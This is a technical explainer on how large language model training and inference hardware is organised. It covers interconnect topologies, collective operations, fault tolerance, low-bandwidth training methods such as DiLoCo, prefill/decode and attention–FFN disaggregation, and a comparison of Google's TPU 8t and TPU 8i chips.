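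How well inference can hide its communication is less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method that divides the experts into small groups and sends data for one group while the chip computes another. For each token and expert, V4-Pro needs 6hd operations and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the length of the token's list and d is the expert's inner width. That is 2d operations per byte, so each GB/s of bandwidth can support 6.1 teraFLOPS of arithmetic, and a 50 GB/s adapter can support about 300. This rule ignores delay, so it suits training and prefill better than decode with small batches.

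*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) reports much less favourable results. In 192 simulations of inference with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, communication took up 95.6% of the average running time. However, the study adds communication and computation times together as if they never overlapped, so its figure includes communication that a system like DeepSeek's could hide by computing at the same time.

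Model designers can also reduce the traffic. DeepSeek's GPUs have links about four times as fast within a server as between servers. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over eight servers and designed the model so that each token uses experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the slower network once per server, so it makes at most four trips instead of eight, and the faster links then carry it to the right GPUs within each server.

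### How many chips work together

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links. NVIDIA's current racks have domains of 72 GPUs. Google connects 9,600 of its TPU 8t training chips in one domain, which it calls a superpod. A second network, Virgo, connects more than 134,000 of these chips in one data-centre fabric. Gupta and Mugazambi put its total bandwidth at 47 petabits per second, or about 44 GB/s per chip, which is close to the speed of DeepSeek's adapters. They also write that Google's software can join several such fabrics to train one model on more than a million chips.

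These statements describe what the system can do, and published training runs are smaller. In the November 2026 round of the MLPerf Training benchmark, NVIDIA's largest entry had 10,240 GPUs and Google's had 8,192 TPUs of the previous generation, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. But companies do train across buildings. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta has already trained models on the first part of a cluster in Ohio that will eventually join about a million GPUs in several buildings.

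Serving needs far fewer chips per copy of the model. *ISER-MoE* (2026) describes tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one rack of GB300 GPUs. Each system used 40 to 56 GPUs, with one group of 16 or 32 for decode and one to five groups of eight for prefill. The systems handled between 388 and 2,626 requests at once. CoreWeave's benchmark run with DeepSeek-R1, described earlier, used 68 GPUs.

To serve more users, an operator runs more copies of the model, each on its own group of tens or hundreds of chips. Chips within a group need very short communication delays, but the copies exchange no data apart from any stored KV caches they share. A service with 100,000 chips therefore doesn't need a network that lets all of them work on one problem.

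### Torus and Boardfly

Google wires its two chips differently for this reason. TPU 8t uses a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its six nearest neighbours and each row wraps around to form a ring. A message to a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Because the rows are rings, it never has to travel more than halfway along any of them. For 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, the longest path is

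8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops.

Long paths matter little in training if most messages go to neighbours, as they do in a ring all-reduce. Hardwareluxx lists Google's MLPerf entry as an 8 × 32 × 32 arrangement, whose longest path would be 36 hops if it were a full torus. But in expert-parallel decode, any chip may have to send data to any other in each layer, and the layer can't finish until the last message arrives.

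For TPU 8i, its inference chip, Google designed a network called Boardfly with three levels:

- Four chips on a board connect to one another directly.
- Eight boards form a group of 32 chips, in which each board has a copper link to every other board.
- Up to 36 groups form a pod, with optical links between every pair of groups.

A full pod has 1,152 chips, and up to 1,024 are active at a time. Its longest path is seven hops. Google doesn't list these hops, but a route between two distant groups can account for them: one hop on each of four boards, one between boards in the first group, one between groups, and one between boards in the second group.

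Google reports that Boardfly improves latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy workloads. This is the manufacturer's best case, but it is plausible because Boardfly's longest path is 56% shorter than the torus's. The average path in the torus is eight hops, so typical messages may gain less than the most distant ones. Ma and Patterson recommend this type of network for inference, but note that it may sacrifice some bandwidth for lower latency. ServeTheHome reports that TPU 8i supports several topologies, so the choice isn't permanent.

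### Collective operations beside the network ports

A collective operation is a communication step in which many chips combine or exchange data at once. Tensor parallelism needs one whenever chips add up their partial results. Without special hardware, incoming data has to travel from the network ports to the processor's arithmetic units, often through HBM, and the sum has to return to the ports before the chip can send it on.

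TPU 8i has a separate unit for collective operations, the Collectives Acceleration Engine. It sits next to the network ports on the chip's input/output die, apart from the two dies that do the model's arithmetic. The unit adds up incoming data without sending it to the compute dies or accessing HBM. Google says this makes the on-chip part of a collective operation up to five times faster. The time data spends travelling between chips stays the same.

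The Llama 3 405B example from the section on batch size shows how much this could help. With 128 chips, collective operations took up 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds per token. If half of that time were on-chip delay, a fivefold reduction in that delay would raise the speed from 776 to about 940 tokens per second. The one-half share is a guess, because Google hasn't published the breakdown.

Training benefits from such hardware too, mainly because it frees the arithmetic units for other work. Zhao and colleagues report that communication occupied up to 20 of an H800's processors during training; the closely related H100 has 132. For inference, DeepSeek uses the network adapters to handle the all-to-all exchange. TPU 8t has dedicated units called SparseCores that handle table lookups and some collective operations.

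Network switches can also do some of the chips' work. Ma and Patterson suggest switches that add up the results passing through them. *ISER-MoE* uses switches to copy the weights of busy experts to other GPUs, which spreads the load. In its tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this raised output per GPU by 1.4–1.9%, but performance varied between runs, and the study compares only the best run of each version.

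### When a chip fails

In ordinary training, all chips have to finish a step before any can start the next one. If a chip fails, part of the gradients or the model itself is missing, so the whole job stops. Engineers then have to replace the chip and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer data, losing the work done since it was saved.

Failures become more frequent with every chip added:

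time between failures = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips.

The Google paper assumes that each chip fails once a year, a deliberately harsh rate. A superpod of 9,600 chips would then have a failure every 55 minutes, and a job with 1.2 million chips would have one every 26 seconds. A decode group of 32 chips would fail once every 11 days. Its users would lose their KV caches, but other copies of the model could rebuild the caches from the text and continue. A service with 100 copies would lose 1% of its capacity.

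Ma and Patterson propose keeping a spare chip next to each serving group. They also suggest that, if small errors are acceptable, a chip could stop waiting for a late message and use an earlier result.

Vahdat writes that Google designed TPU 8t for more than 97% "goodput", the share of time spent on useful training. Monitoring software detects faulty links and routes data around them without stopping the job. When a chip fails, optical switches disconnect it and connect a spare, and the job resumes from a checkpoint. The 97% figure is a target, and Google has not published measurements of the goodput it achieves. Even at 97%, a 90-day run would lose up to 2.7 days of useful training.

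Another option is to stop requiring all chips to stay synchronized. The Google paper simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. If every failure stops the job, goodput is 27%. If the job drops the affected chips and continues with the rest, goodput is 58%. Dividing the chips into eight groups that can advance independently raises it to 88%. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares 88% with 27%. Comparing it with 58% is fairer, since Google already uses software that can drop failed chips.

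### Training over slow links

The independent groups come from research on training models across several places linked by ordinary network connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, without special methods, exchanging the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over a typical home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second would take eight days per step and about 5,000 years for the full run.

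DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchange much rarer:

1. Each site starts with the same weights and trains for H steps on its own data, without contacting the others.
2. It then calculates how far its weights have moved.
3. The sites average these changes, and a second optimizer applies the result to the shared weights.
4. All sites continue from the new weights.

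This cuts traffic by about a factor of H, which was as high as 500 in the original experiments. Later versions send the changes in number formats that use fewer bits, leave out the smallest changes, or send one part of the model at a time while training continues.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) trained the largest model here, with 107 billion weights, over a network of 1 gigabit per second. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented large run, which trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. About 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, and a blockchain-based system rewarded them for the computing power they contributed. After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits. This shrank the data 146-fold, from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

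Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads. These figures are inconsistent, because each participant had to download about 2 GB from each of the 19 others, which takes ten minutes at that speed. Confusing megabits with megabytes would roughly explain the difference. Either way, the connections were far slower than those in a data centre.

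The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. The training data differed, so we can't isolate the effect of the slow network from these results, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

Google's tests are better controlled. It trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once in eight independent groups. Ordinary training averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, while training in groups averaged 69.8 and 58.8. The two methods also performed about equally at 9 billion weights, the largest size in the comparison. Google then trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was over 20 times faster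 than ordinary training on the same links, but Google's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning ordinary training would have reserved more bandwidth.

In a simulation with eight data centres, training the 5-billion-weight model required 198 gigabits per second with the ordinary method and 0.84 with the new one. The new method itself cut the requirement by a factor of about 60, and sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cut it by another factor of four. In tests with a smaller model, 4-bit numbers raised the error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B could still use 2 bits because each participant saved what it had left out of each update and added it to later ones.

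Quality may suffer more as the number of sites grows. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes DiLoCo as trading accuracy in averaging for lower traffic. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the loss would be equivalent to a sixfold cut in computation, though nobody has tested this. In Google's experiments, quality held up with eight groups and fell slightly with 16.

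DiLoCo and its successors reduce the need for fast links between sites, but not within them. In every run covered here that has published details, each site held a complete copy of the model. For the 535-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, that would take at least 44 B200s joined by fast links at every site. Some groups have split a single model across the internet instead, but only with models of about 8 billion weights.

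The computing power at such sites is also limited. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, within the range Epoch AI gave for those earlier runs.

Large companies still invest in fast connections. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join data centres because single sites run short of power and space. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI considers a training run across a dozen distant sites feasible, but expects developers to enlarge single sites first.

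Post-training can tolerate slow links more easily because most of its work is generating answers, and the machines generating them don't need to exchange gradients. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to generate answers for a 32-billion-weight model. But each answer has to be generated on one machine or a group of nearby machines. Light in a fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, so if DeepSeek-V3's experts were that far apart, the two trips in each of its 61 layers would add 0.6 seconds to every token.

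## What is gained by running prefill and decode on separate machines?

On a machine that runs both prefill and decode, a long prompt delays the next token for every other user. Processing a 128K-token prompt for Llama 3.1 70B in one pass would pause the other conversations on a Rubin GPU for at least 10 seconds. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a milder slowdown on a shared server, where long prompts raised the 99th percentile of decode delay about 4.9-fold and short prompts had almost no effect.

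Disaggregated serving avoids these pauses by running prefill on one group of machines and decode on another. But the KV cache then has to cross a network, and the operator has to decide how many machines each phase gets.

The gain can be large even with short prompts. In *DistServe*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this with a 13-billion-weight model on A100 GPUs, using 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. A GPU running both phases could handle 1.6 requests per second while keeping 90% of them within set limits on time to first token and time per output token. A GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6 requests per second, and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU can therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU running both phases.

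### One request, two machines

In DistServe, a request takes this route:

1. A central controller sends the prompt to the prefill machine with the shortest queue.
2. That machine runs prefill, produces the first token and keeps the KV cache in its own memory.
3. The controller assigns the request to the least busy decode machine, which fetches the cache when it is ready for it.
4. The decode machine adds the conversation to its batch and generates the rest of the answer.

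Because the decode machine fetches the cache, a burst of prompts fills memory on the prefill side instead of overloading the decode side. But each side needs a full copy of the weights. A model with 175 billion 16-bit weights takes 350 GB, so two copies don't fit in a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. The two sides also depend on each other, so if several prefill machines feed one decode machine and it fails, none of them can hand off their caches.

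Separating prefill and decode lets each divide the model among its GPUs differently. When Zhong and colleagues ran prefill for a 66-billion-weight model on two GPUs, tensor parallelism gave a shorter time to first token than pipeline parallelism at low request rates, because it processes each prompt faster. At high rates, most of the delay came from queueing, and pipeline parallelism did better.

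In its best cases, on older models, DistServe served 7.4 times as many requests as the leading systems of the time, or met latency limits 12.6 times tighter. Splitwise, another 2024 system, also ran the two phases on separate machines. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) cites it for the point that the two groups of machines can then use different hardware.

The industry took a while to adopt this separation. In June 2025, *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar et al., 2025), a study from NVIDIA, described large-scale use as still limited because the systems were so complex to configure. In November 2026, *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) called the separation standard industry practice, supported by NVIDIA's Dynamo software and by the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. Kimi's Mooncake and the DeepSeek-V4-Pro systems in the previous section also work this way.

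Separation also lets an operator run prefill with a model that takes less compute. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a reduced prefill model trained jointly with the full model, so the full model can decode directly from the reduced model's cache.

### Moving the cache

The 43 GB cache of a 128K-token prompt in Llama 3.1 70B takes about 0.9 seconds to transfer over a 400-gigabit link (50 GB/s). DeepSeek-V3's cache, about a fifth as large, takes about 0.2 seconds.

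Most of this transfer can happen during prefill. Prefill completes the cache one layer at a time, so the machine can send the first layer's keys and values while it computes the second. Each of Llama's 80 layers takes at least 125 milliseconds to compute on one Rubin GPU, and its share of the cache takes 11 milliseconds to send. When prefill ends, only the last layer's share is left to send, which takes another 11 milliseconds.

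To hide the transfer completely, each prefill GPU needs a sending bandwidth of at least

cache bytes ÷ (prefill time × number of GPUs sharing the prompt).

Here that is 4.3 GB/s. Mitra and colleagues point out that the requirement falls as prompts get longer, since the arithmetic of attention grows faster than the cache. On the receiving side, a decode GPU must take in a new cache whenever a conversation ends and another takes its place:

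batch size × cache bytes ÷ (time per output token × answer length).

In the earlier TPU 8i example, with 256 conversations of 0.67 GB each and 24 milliseconds per step, answers of 500 tokens require 14 GB/s. Answers of 50 tokens would require 143 GB/s, nearly three times what the link can carry. Short answers to long prompts therefore need the most network bandwidth. For the DeepSeek-R1 workloads that Mitra and colleagues simulated, existing data-centre bandwidth was enough.

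Zhong and colleagues had much slower links between servers, at 25 gigabits per second. They also used models with the original multi-head attention, whose caches are large. In a 66-billion-weight model, a prompt of just 512 tokens produced a 1.13 GB cache, so one link could have carried fewer than three requests per second. DistServe therefore placed matching layers of the prefill and decode copies of the model in the same server, where the GPUs have much faster links.

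Long conversations add extra work because the prefill machines don't have the keys and values for answers generated on the decode machines. In the usual design, each new user message therefore goes through prefill and transfer again. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* considers letting the decode machine process later messages itself. This could suit coding agents because about 96% of their prompt tokens are already cached, and processing the few thousand new ones delays other users much less than processing a full prompt would.

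### How many machines for each phase?

The two groups are balanced when they can handle the same number of requests per second. The number of prefill machines per decode machine should therefore be

(prompt length ÷ prefill speed) ÷ (answer length ÷ decode speed),

with both speeds in tokens per second per machine. In the DistServe example, prefill runs at about 2,870 tokens per second and decode at 640, which gives a ratio of 1.8, or roughly two to one.

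If answers double to 128 tokens and the speeds stay the same, the ideal ratio of prefill to decode GPUs falls to 0.9. A system with two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU can then handle only 5 requests per second, and its prefill GPUs are idle more than half the time. If prompts double instead, the ratio rises to 3.6, and the system handles 5.6 requests per second with the decode GPU idle almost half the time. On shared machines, whichever phase has more work can use the spare capacity. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) calls this imbalance between fixed groups a systematic weakness of disaggregation.

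For agents, a small change in the cache hit rate can greatly change the ratio of prefill to decode machines. A drop from 96% to 92% doubles the number of new tokens and roughly doubles the prefill machines needed.

The best ratio of prefill to decode GPUs also depends on the speed promised to users. In simulations by Mitra and colleagues, 3.5 prefill GPUs per decode GPU worked well for DeepSeek-R1 when users could accept slow output. A ratio of 0.5 was better for fast output, which requires small decode batches, so each decode GPU produces fewer tokens.

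DistServe tracks average prompt lengths, answer lengths and request rates, and calculates a new division of machines between prefill and decode when they shift. The calculation takes seconds and reloading the weights takes minutes, which is fast enough for changes over the course of a day but not for a sudden surge.

### Chunked prefill

The main alternative is to keep both phases on the same machine and cut long prompts into chunks. This method, introduced in the section on batch size, comes from a system called Sarathi-Serve. *PolyServe* (2025) describes how the software caps the number of tokens in each step, admits one token for every conversation in decode, and then fills the remaining places with a chunk of a waiting prompt. The chunk uses arithmetic capacity that decode would leave idle, and the machine reads the weights once for both.

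Chunks still delay other users somewhat, and each one has to reread the cache of all the chunks before it, as Zhong and colleagues point out. With N chunks, the chip loads N(N + 1)/2 chunks' worth of cache instead of N. For a 128K-token Llama prompt in chunks of 512 tokens, that comes to about 5.5 TB, which a Rubin GPU can read in 0.3 seconds. The arithmetic takes at least 10 seconds, so the reading time is relatively small for a model with grouped-query attention. It would be eight times as long if each of Llama's heads had its own keys and values.

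Compressed attention has a different problem. According to Mitra and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 has to expand the compressed cache of earlier chunks again for each new chunk unless the software temporarily stores the expanded version.

### When each method wins

Whether to separate prefill and decode depends partly on which delay matters more. In *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated Llama 2 70B on a cluster of A100s that received 12 requests per second to summarise scientific papers. The table shows the share of requests that met the limits on both delays.

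| Limit on time to first token | Limit on time per output token | Shared machines | Separate machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 s | 60 ms | 7% | 98% |
| 5 s | 250 ms | 97% | 42% |
| 6 s | 100 ms | 16% | 50% |

When prefill and decode share machines, every GPU can work on waiting prompts, so first tokens arrive sooner, but processing the prompts slows decode. Separate machines prevent that slowdown but leave fewer GPUs for prefill. Neither method did well when the limits on the wait for the first token and the time between later tokens were both moderately tight. To address this, Zuo and colleagues built TaiChi, in which all machines do both jobs, but some process prompts in large chunks and others in small ones. A request can run prefill on the first kind and decode on the second, and the software can move the request again if it has time to spare. Under balanced limits, TaiChi served up to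 77% more requests within the limits than existing systems.

Mitra and colleagues simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and found that separation helped most when prompts were much longer than answers and models had more than 10 billion weights. Larger models run on more GPUs, which gives more options for dividing them differently in each phase. Chunking was most useful for long answers and relaxed speed targets.

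Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, which simulated eight models with answers of about 1,000 tokens. On hypothetical custom chips, shared machines won for all eight models when prompts and answers were equally long, but separation won for seven when prompts were 100 times as long as answers. The results for existing GPUs are harder to interpret. Separation won for all eight models even with prompts of about 10 tokens, which need hardly any prefill. With equal lengths, separate machines had from 0.01 to 2.64 times the throughput of shared ones. A hundredfold loss is hard to explain by separation alone, so the search for good configurations probably failed in some cases.

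Separation worsened performance in two tests on small systems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that separating the phases within one server made requests slower, with long prompts as well as short ones, because the transfer took more time than the separation saved. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) also reported worse performance when it paired one prefill instance with one decode instance. Reasoning models write long answers, so a one-to-one ratio probably left the prefill side idle much of the time. Neither test rules out gains in a large data centre, where an operator can choose the ratio more freely.

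### Splitting decode again

Decode can also be split, because attention uses the caches and the feed-forward layers hold most of the weights. Some systems run attention and the feed-forward layers on separate machines, a design called attention–FFN (feed-forward network) disaggregation.

*AFD-Ledger* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how moving the experts to separate machines affects memory for Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its attention weights take up 3.7 GB and its experts 227 GB. If four GB200 GPUs share the experts, each has room for the caches of about 87 conversations of 8,000 tokens. Without any experts, the same GPU has room for 123. The machines with the experts benefit too, because they pool tokens from many attention machines, which gives each expert a larger batch.

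As in expert parallelism, each token's list of numbers has to travel to the expert machines and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese company StepFun, also counts three bytes per number for the round trip. A list of 7,168 numbers then takes 21.5 KB per layer if it goes to only one expert machine. DeepSeek-V3 has lists of that length and 58 such layers, so each output token's list crosses the network 116 times, for a total of 1.2 MB.

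A 500-token answer would move about 0.6 GB, far less than the cache of a long prompt. The problem is delay, because 116 crossings at 5 microseconds each add about 0.6 milliseconds to each token. That hardly matters at 20 tokens per second, but at 500 tokens per second it is more than a quarter of the time available for each token.

The software avoids idle time by splitting the batch in two and alternating the halves, so that one is in attention while the other is with the experts. In *MegaScale-Infer*, a system from ByteDance, this gave 1.9 times the throughput of a single batch. Splitting the batch into three, so that data could also travel while both sides were calculating, raised throughput by another 10–38%.

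The two sides have to take about equally long, which is hard to maintain. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) points out that the attention load keeps changing, so one side often waits for the other. The best ratio of attention machines to expert machines also changes with text length. In *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-235B needed five attention machines per expert machine with texts of 4,000 tokens and eleven with 16,000.

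### Does the second split pay?

In early results, MegaScale-Infer produced 1.28 to 1.90 times as many tokens per GPU as NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, with a limit of 150 milliseconds per output token. StepFun reported 4,039 tokens per second per GPU for its Step-3 model, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3. But StepFun had also designed Step-3's attention to run efficiently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

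Most of the advantage disappeared when later studies compared the split with better shared systems. An operator can also free memory by spreading the experts over many GPUs in a rack, so that each holds only a few. Fu and colleagues tested three models on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. Their split system was 1.30 to 2.36 times as fast per GPU as shared systems that spread the experts over only four GPUs, but 0.99 to 1.17 times as fast as the best shared arrangement.

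Qiu and colleagues explain the difference by multiplying three ratios, each comparing the split system with the shared one. The figures are for Qwen3-235B with texts of 8,000 tokens.

| Shared system spreads experts over | Share of GPUs that hold conversations | Conversations per GPU | Speed of each step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPUs | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| 72 GPUs | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

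The GPUs that hold the experts don't serve conversations themselves, so the split has to allow large enough batches to make up for the lost capacity. A 50% increase in batch size can be enough, but a 2% increase is not.

The second row is a model's prediction. Fu and colleagues later measured a gain of 10% for the same language model and text length, a result 11% above the prediction. That gap is slightly larger than the 6.6–9.6% errors that Qiu and colleagues found when they checked their model against three real deployments. Qiu and colleagues' finding that the split is better in only 7 of 36 settings with a single type of chip may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic. Hadidi's model, which showed no robust advantage for the split, also predicts lower results than Fu and colleagues measured. For Qwen3-235B, it predicts a 6% loss at both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, whereas they measured gains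 of 10% and 17%. The numbers of GPUs may have differed, however.

The case for the split is stronger when each side can use a different chip. ByteDance ran attention on NVIDIA's H20, which has plenty of memory bandwidth, and the experts on the L40S, which does arithmetic cheaply. This produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per dollar as H20s alone. But when Qiu and colleagues considered all of ByteDance's candidate GPUs for both designs, a shared system of L40S chips did about 5% better than the best split. Across their tests, the same pair of chips could deliver from 0.48 to 1.8 times the throughput of a shared system, depending on the budget and the speed target.

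Fu and colleagues estimate an ideal speedup of 2.48x if the experts ran on separate SRAM-based chips and the system used speculative decoding. The estimate counts only the GPUs and leaves out the cost of the SRAM-based chips.

Forys and colleagues also simulated a four-way split, which separates attention from the feed-forward layers in both prefill and decode. With prompts 100 times as long as answers, this split was the best design for six of the eight models on custom chips. On existing GPUs, it usually did no better than separating only prefill and decode, because the search selected the H100 for 31 of the 32 roles. When the search could design the chips freely, both parts of decode got the same large, fast memory, but the feed-forward layers got 2,500 teraFLOPS and attention got only 25 to 250.

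## How do cloud companies' training and inference chips differ?

Google built its first TPU more than a decade ago as an inference card. Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) gives voice recognition and translation as the original reasons for building it, since large language models did not yet exist. The next TPU was for training, and Google has roughly alternated between the two since then, according to ServeTheHome's account of Google's talk at Hot Chips 2026, a chip designers' conference. Google used what it learned from each kind of chip to design the other, because training's forward pass is the same calculation as inference.

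The "training" and "inference" labels never matched the chips' uses exactly. Techzine's *Google launches long-awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing* described Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, as built specifically for inference. But Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, also offers it for large-scale training, and Google used it for its MLPerf Training entry of November 2026.

Google announced TPU 8i three months after Ma and Patterson wrote that no GPU or TPU was designed solely for language-model inference, so its design must have been well advanced when they wrote. TPU 8i departs from the earlier pattern of using scaled-down training systems for inference, but it is not quite an inference-only chip, since Gupta and Mugazambi write that both new chips support a model's full life cycle.

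### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

The specifications below come from Gupta and Mugazambi, except the host ratio, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The other ratios are calculated from the specifications.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | 8i relative to 8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Pre-training | Serving, reasoning, post-training | |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 12.6 petaFLOPS | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 0.80 |
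| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 1.33 |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | 1.32 |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB | 3.0 |
| HBM per petaFLOPS | 17 GB | 29 GB | 1.7 |
| Bandwidth per petaFLOPS | 518 GB/s | 852 GB/s | 1.6 |
| SRAM per petaFLOPS | 10 MB | 38 MB | 3.7 |
| Special units | SparseCores | Collectives Acceleration Engine | |
| Host processor | Axion | Axion, one per two chips | |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly | |

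**Arithmetic.** TPU 8t can do 25% more arithmetic per second than Google's inference chip, because arithmetic limits how fast training runs. The extra speed only helps while the matrix units are busy. Between matrix multiplications, a model also does smaller calculations, such as turning attention scores into proportions, and these run on a separate vector unit. If a training step takes 80 milliseconds of matrix work followed by 20 of vector work, using four-bit arithmetic to halve the matrix time shortens the step from 100 milliseconds to 60. If the vector work overlaps completely with the matrix work, the step takes only 40. Google rebalanced the vector unit in TPU 8t to allow more of this overlap.

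At Hot Chips, Google's designers said that inference needs more HBM per unit of arithmetic. TPU 8t has six memory stacks and TPU 8i has eight. The stacks seem to be much the same, since each works out at 36 GB and about 1.1 TB/s on both chips. Reading the whole memory therefore takes 33 milliseconds on either chip, but eight TPU 8i chips can read a given set of weights and caches in about three quarters of the time that eight TPU 8t chips would need.

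The training chip can have less memory because training uses the combined memory of many chips. Training needs about 16 bytes per weight before activations, so the weights, gradients and optimizer data of a model with a trillion weights would take up 16 terabytes. That is less than 1% of the 2 petabytes of HBM in a TPU 8t superpod, which has 9,600 chips. Serving runs on much smaller groups of chips, so the capacity of each one matters more.

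Google's TPU 8t has 12.5% more memory than its predecessor, Ironwood, but 11.5% less bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. The article cites an analysis that explains the lower bandwidth as a way to improve manufacturing yield and reduce the cost of each chip. Google would be unlikely to make that saving if it expected to serve users mainly on this chip.

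**SRAM.** Vahdat writes that Google sized TPU 8i's SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models in production, and that the SRAM keeps the model's "active working set entirely on-chip". A large model's working set only fits when spread across many chips. The 1,024 active chips in a pod have 393 GB of SRAM in total, enough for nine of the 43 GB caches from the earlier Llama example if it held nothing else.

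**Special units.** The SparseCores in TPU 8t speed up embedding lookups, which fetch scattered entries from very large tables. Recommendation systems depend on these lookups because their tables may hold an entry for every user and product. Ironwood had four SparseCores per chip. In TPU 8i, Google replaced them with the unit for collective operations described earlier. The division between training and inference hardware isn't perfectly neat, since TPU 8t's specifications also list an "LLM Decoder Engine", which Gupta and Mugazambi don't explain.

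TPU 8t can also load data from storage into HBM without passing it through the host processor. Google says its storage access is ten times as fast as Ironwood's. Training may draw on hundreds of petabytes of text, images and video, and the chips sit idle if that data arrives late.

Both chips use Axion, Google's own Arm-based CPU, as the host that prepares data and coordinates the work. One Axion serves two TPU 8i chips, whereas one Intel Xeon served four Ironwood chips.

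Google says it doubled link bandwidth per chip over Ironwood for both its training chip and its inference chip, so the two apparently have the same bandwidth and their networks differ in layout.

The designers said they made separate chips now mainly because mixture-of-experts models have created communication bottlenecks that more arithmetic cannot solve, and because Google serves a wider range of applications than before. They also objected to "dark silicon", circuits that take up area and part of the power budget even when a job doesn't use them. ServeTheHome, however, describes the layout of both chips as similar to earlier TPUs, with only a few training-specific features changed in TPU 8t. The same software runs on both chips.

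Google also uses different suppliers for the two chips. According to Tom's Hardware, MediaTek is understood to be designing TPU 8i and Broadcom TPU 8t. Broadcom had been Google's only TPU partner since 2015. A Bank of America analyst estimated that using two suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30%, regardless of how well each chip suits its job.

### What Google's price-performance figures measure

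Google says TPU 8t offers up to 2.7 times as much performance per dollar as Ironwood for large-scale training. It says TPU 8i offers up to 1.8 times as much as Ironwood, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models at low latency. Neither launch post specifies the models, number formats, prices or response speeds behind these figures.

The training figure may depend heavily on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU* lists Ironwood at 4.6 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, and Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic. TPU 8t's 12.6 petaFLOPS, 2.7 times as many, are for 4-bit numbers. That ratio could match the training figure by coincidence, since performance per dollar also depends on price. But Google does compare the two formats when it claims nearly three times as much computing power per pod, with 121 exaFLOPS at 4 bits against 42.5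 at 8 bits.

Google says 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the matrix units, which implies about 6.3 petaFLOPS for TPU 8t at 8 bits, only 1.4 times Ironwood's speed. The speedup in real training would fall between the two ratios because not every operation can use 4-bit numbers, as the designers acknowledged at Hot Chips.

The inference gain is harder to trace to one cause. TPU 8i has only 17% more HBM bandwidth than Ironwood, so bandwidth alone can't explain an 80% gain in decode. Larger batches, shorter communication delays, smaller number formats and a lower price per chip could all contribute.

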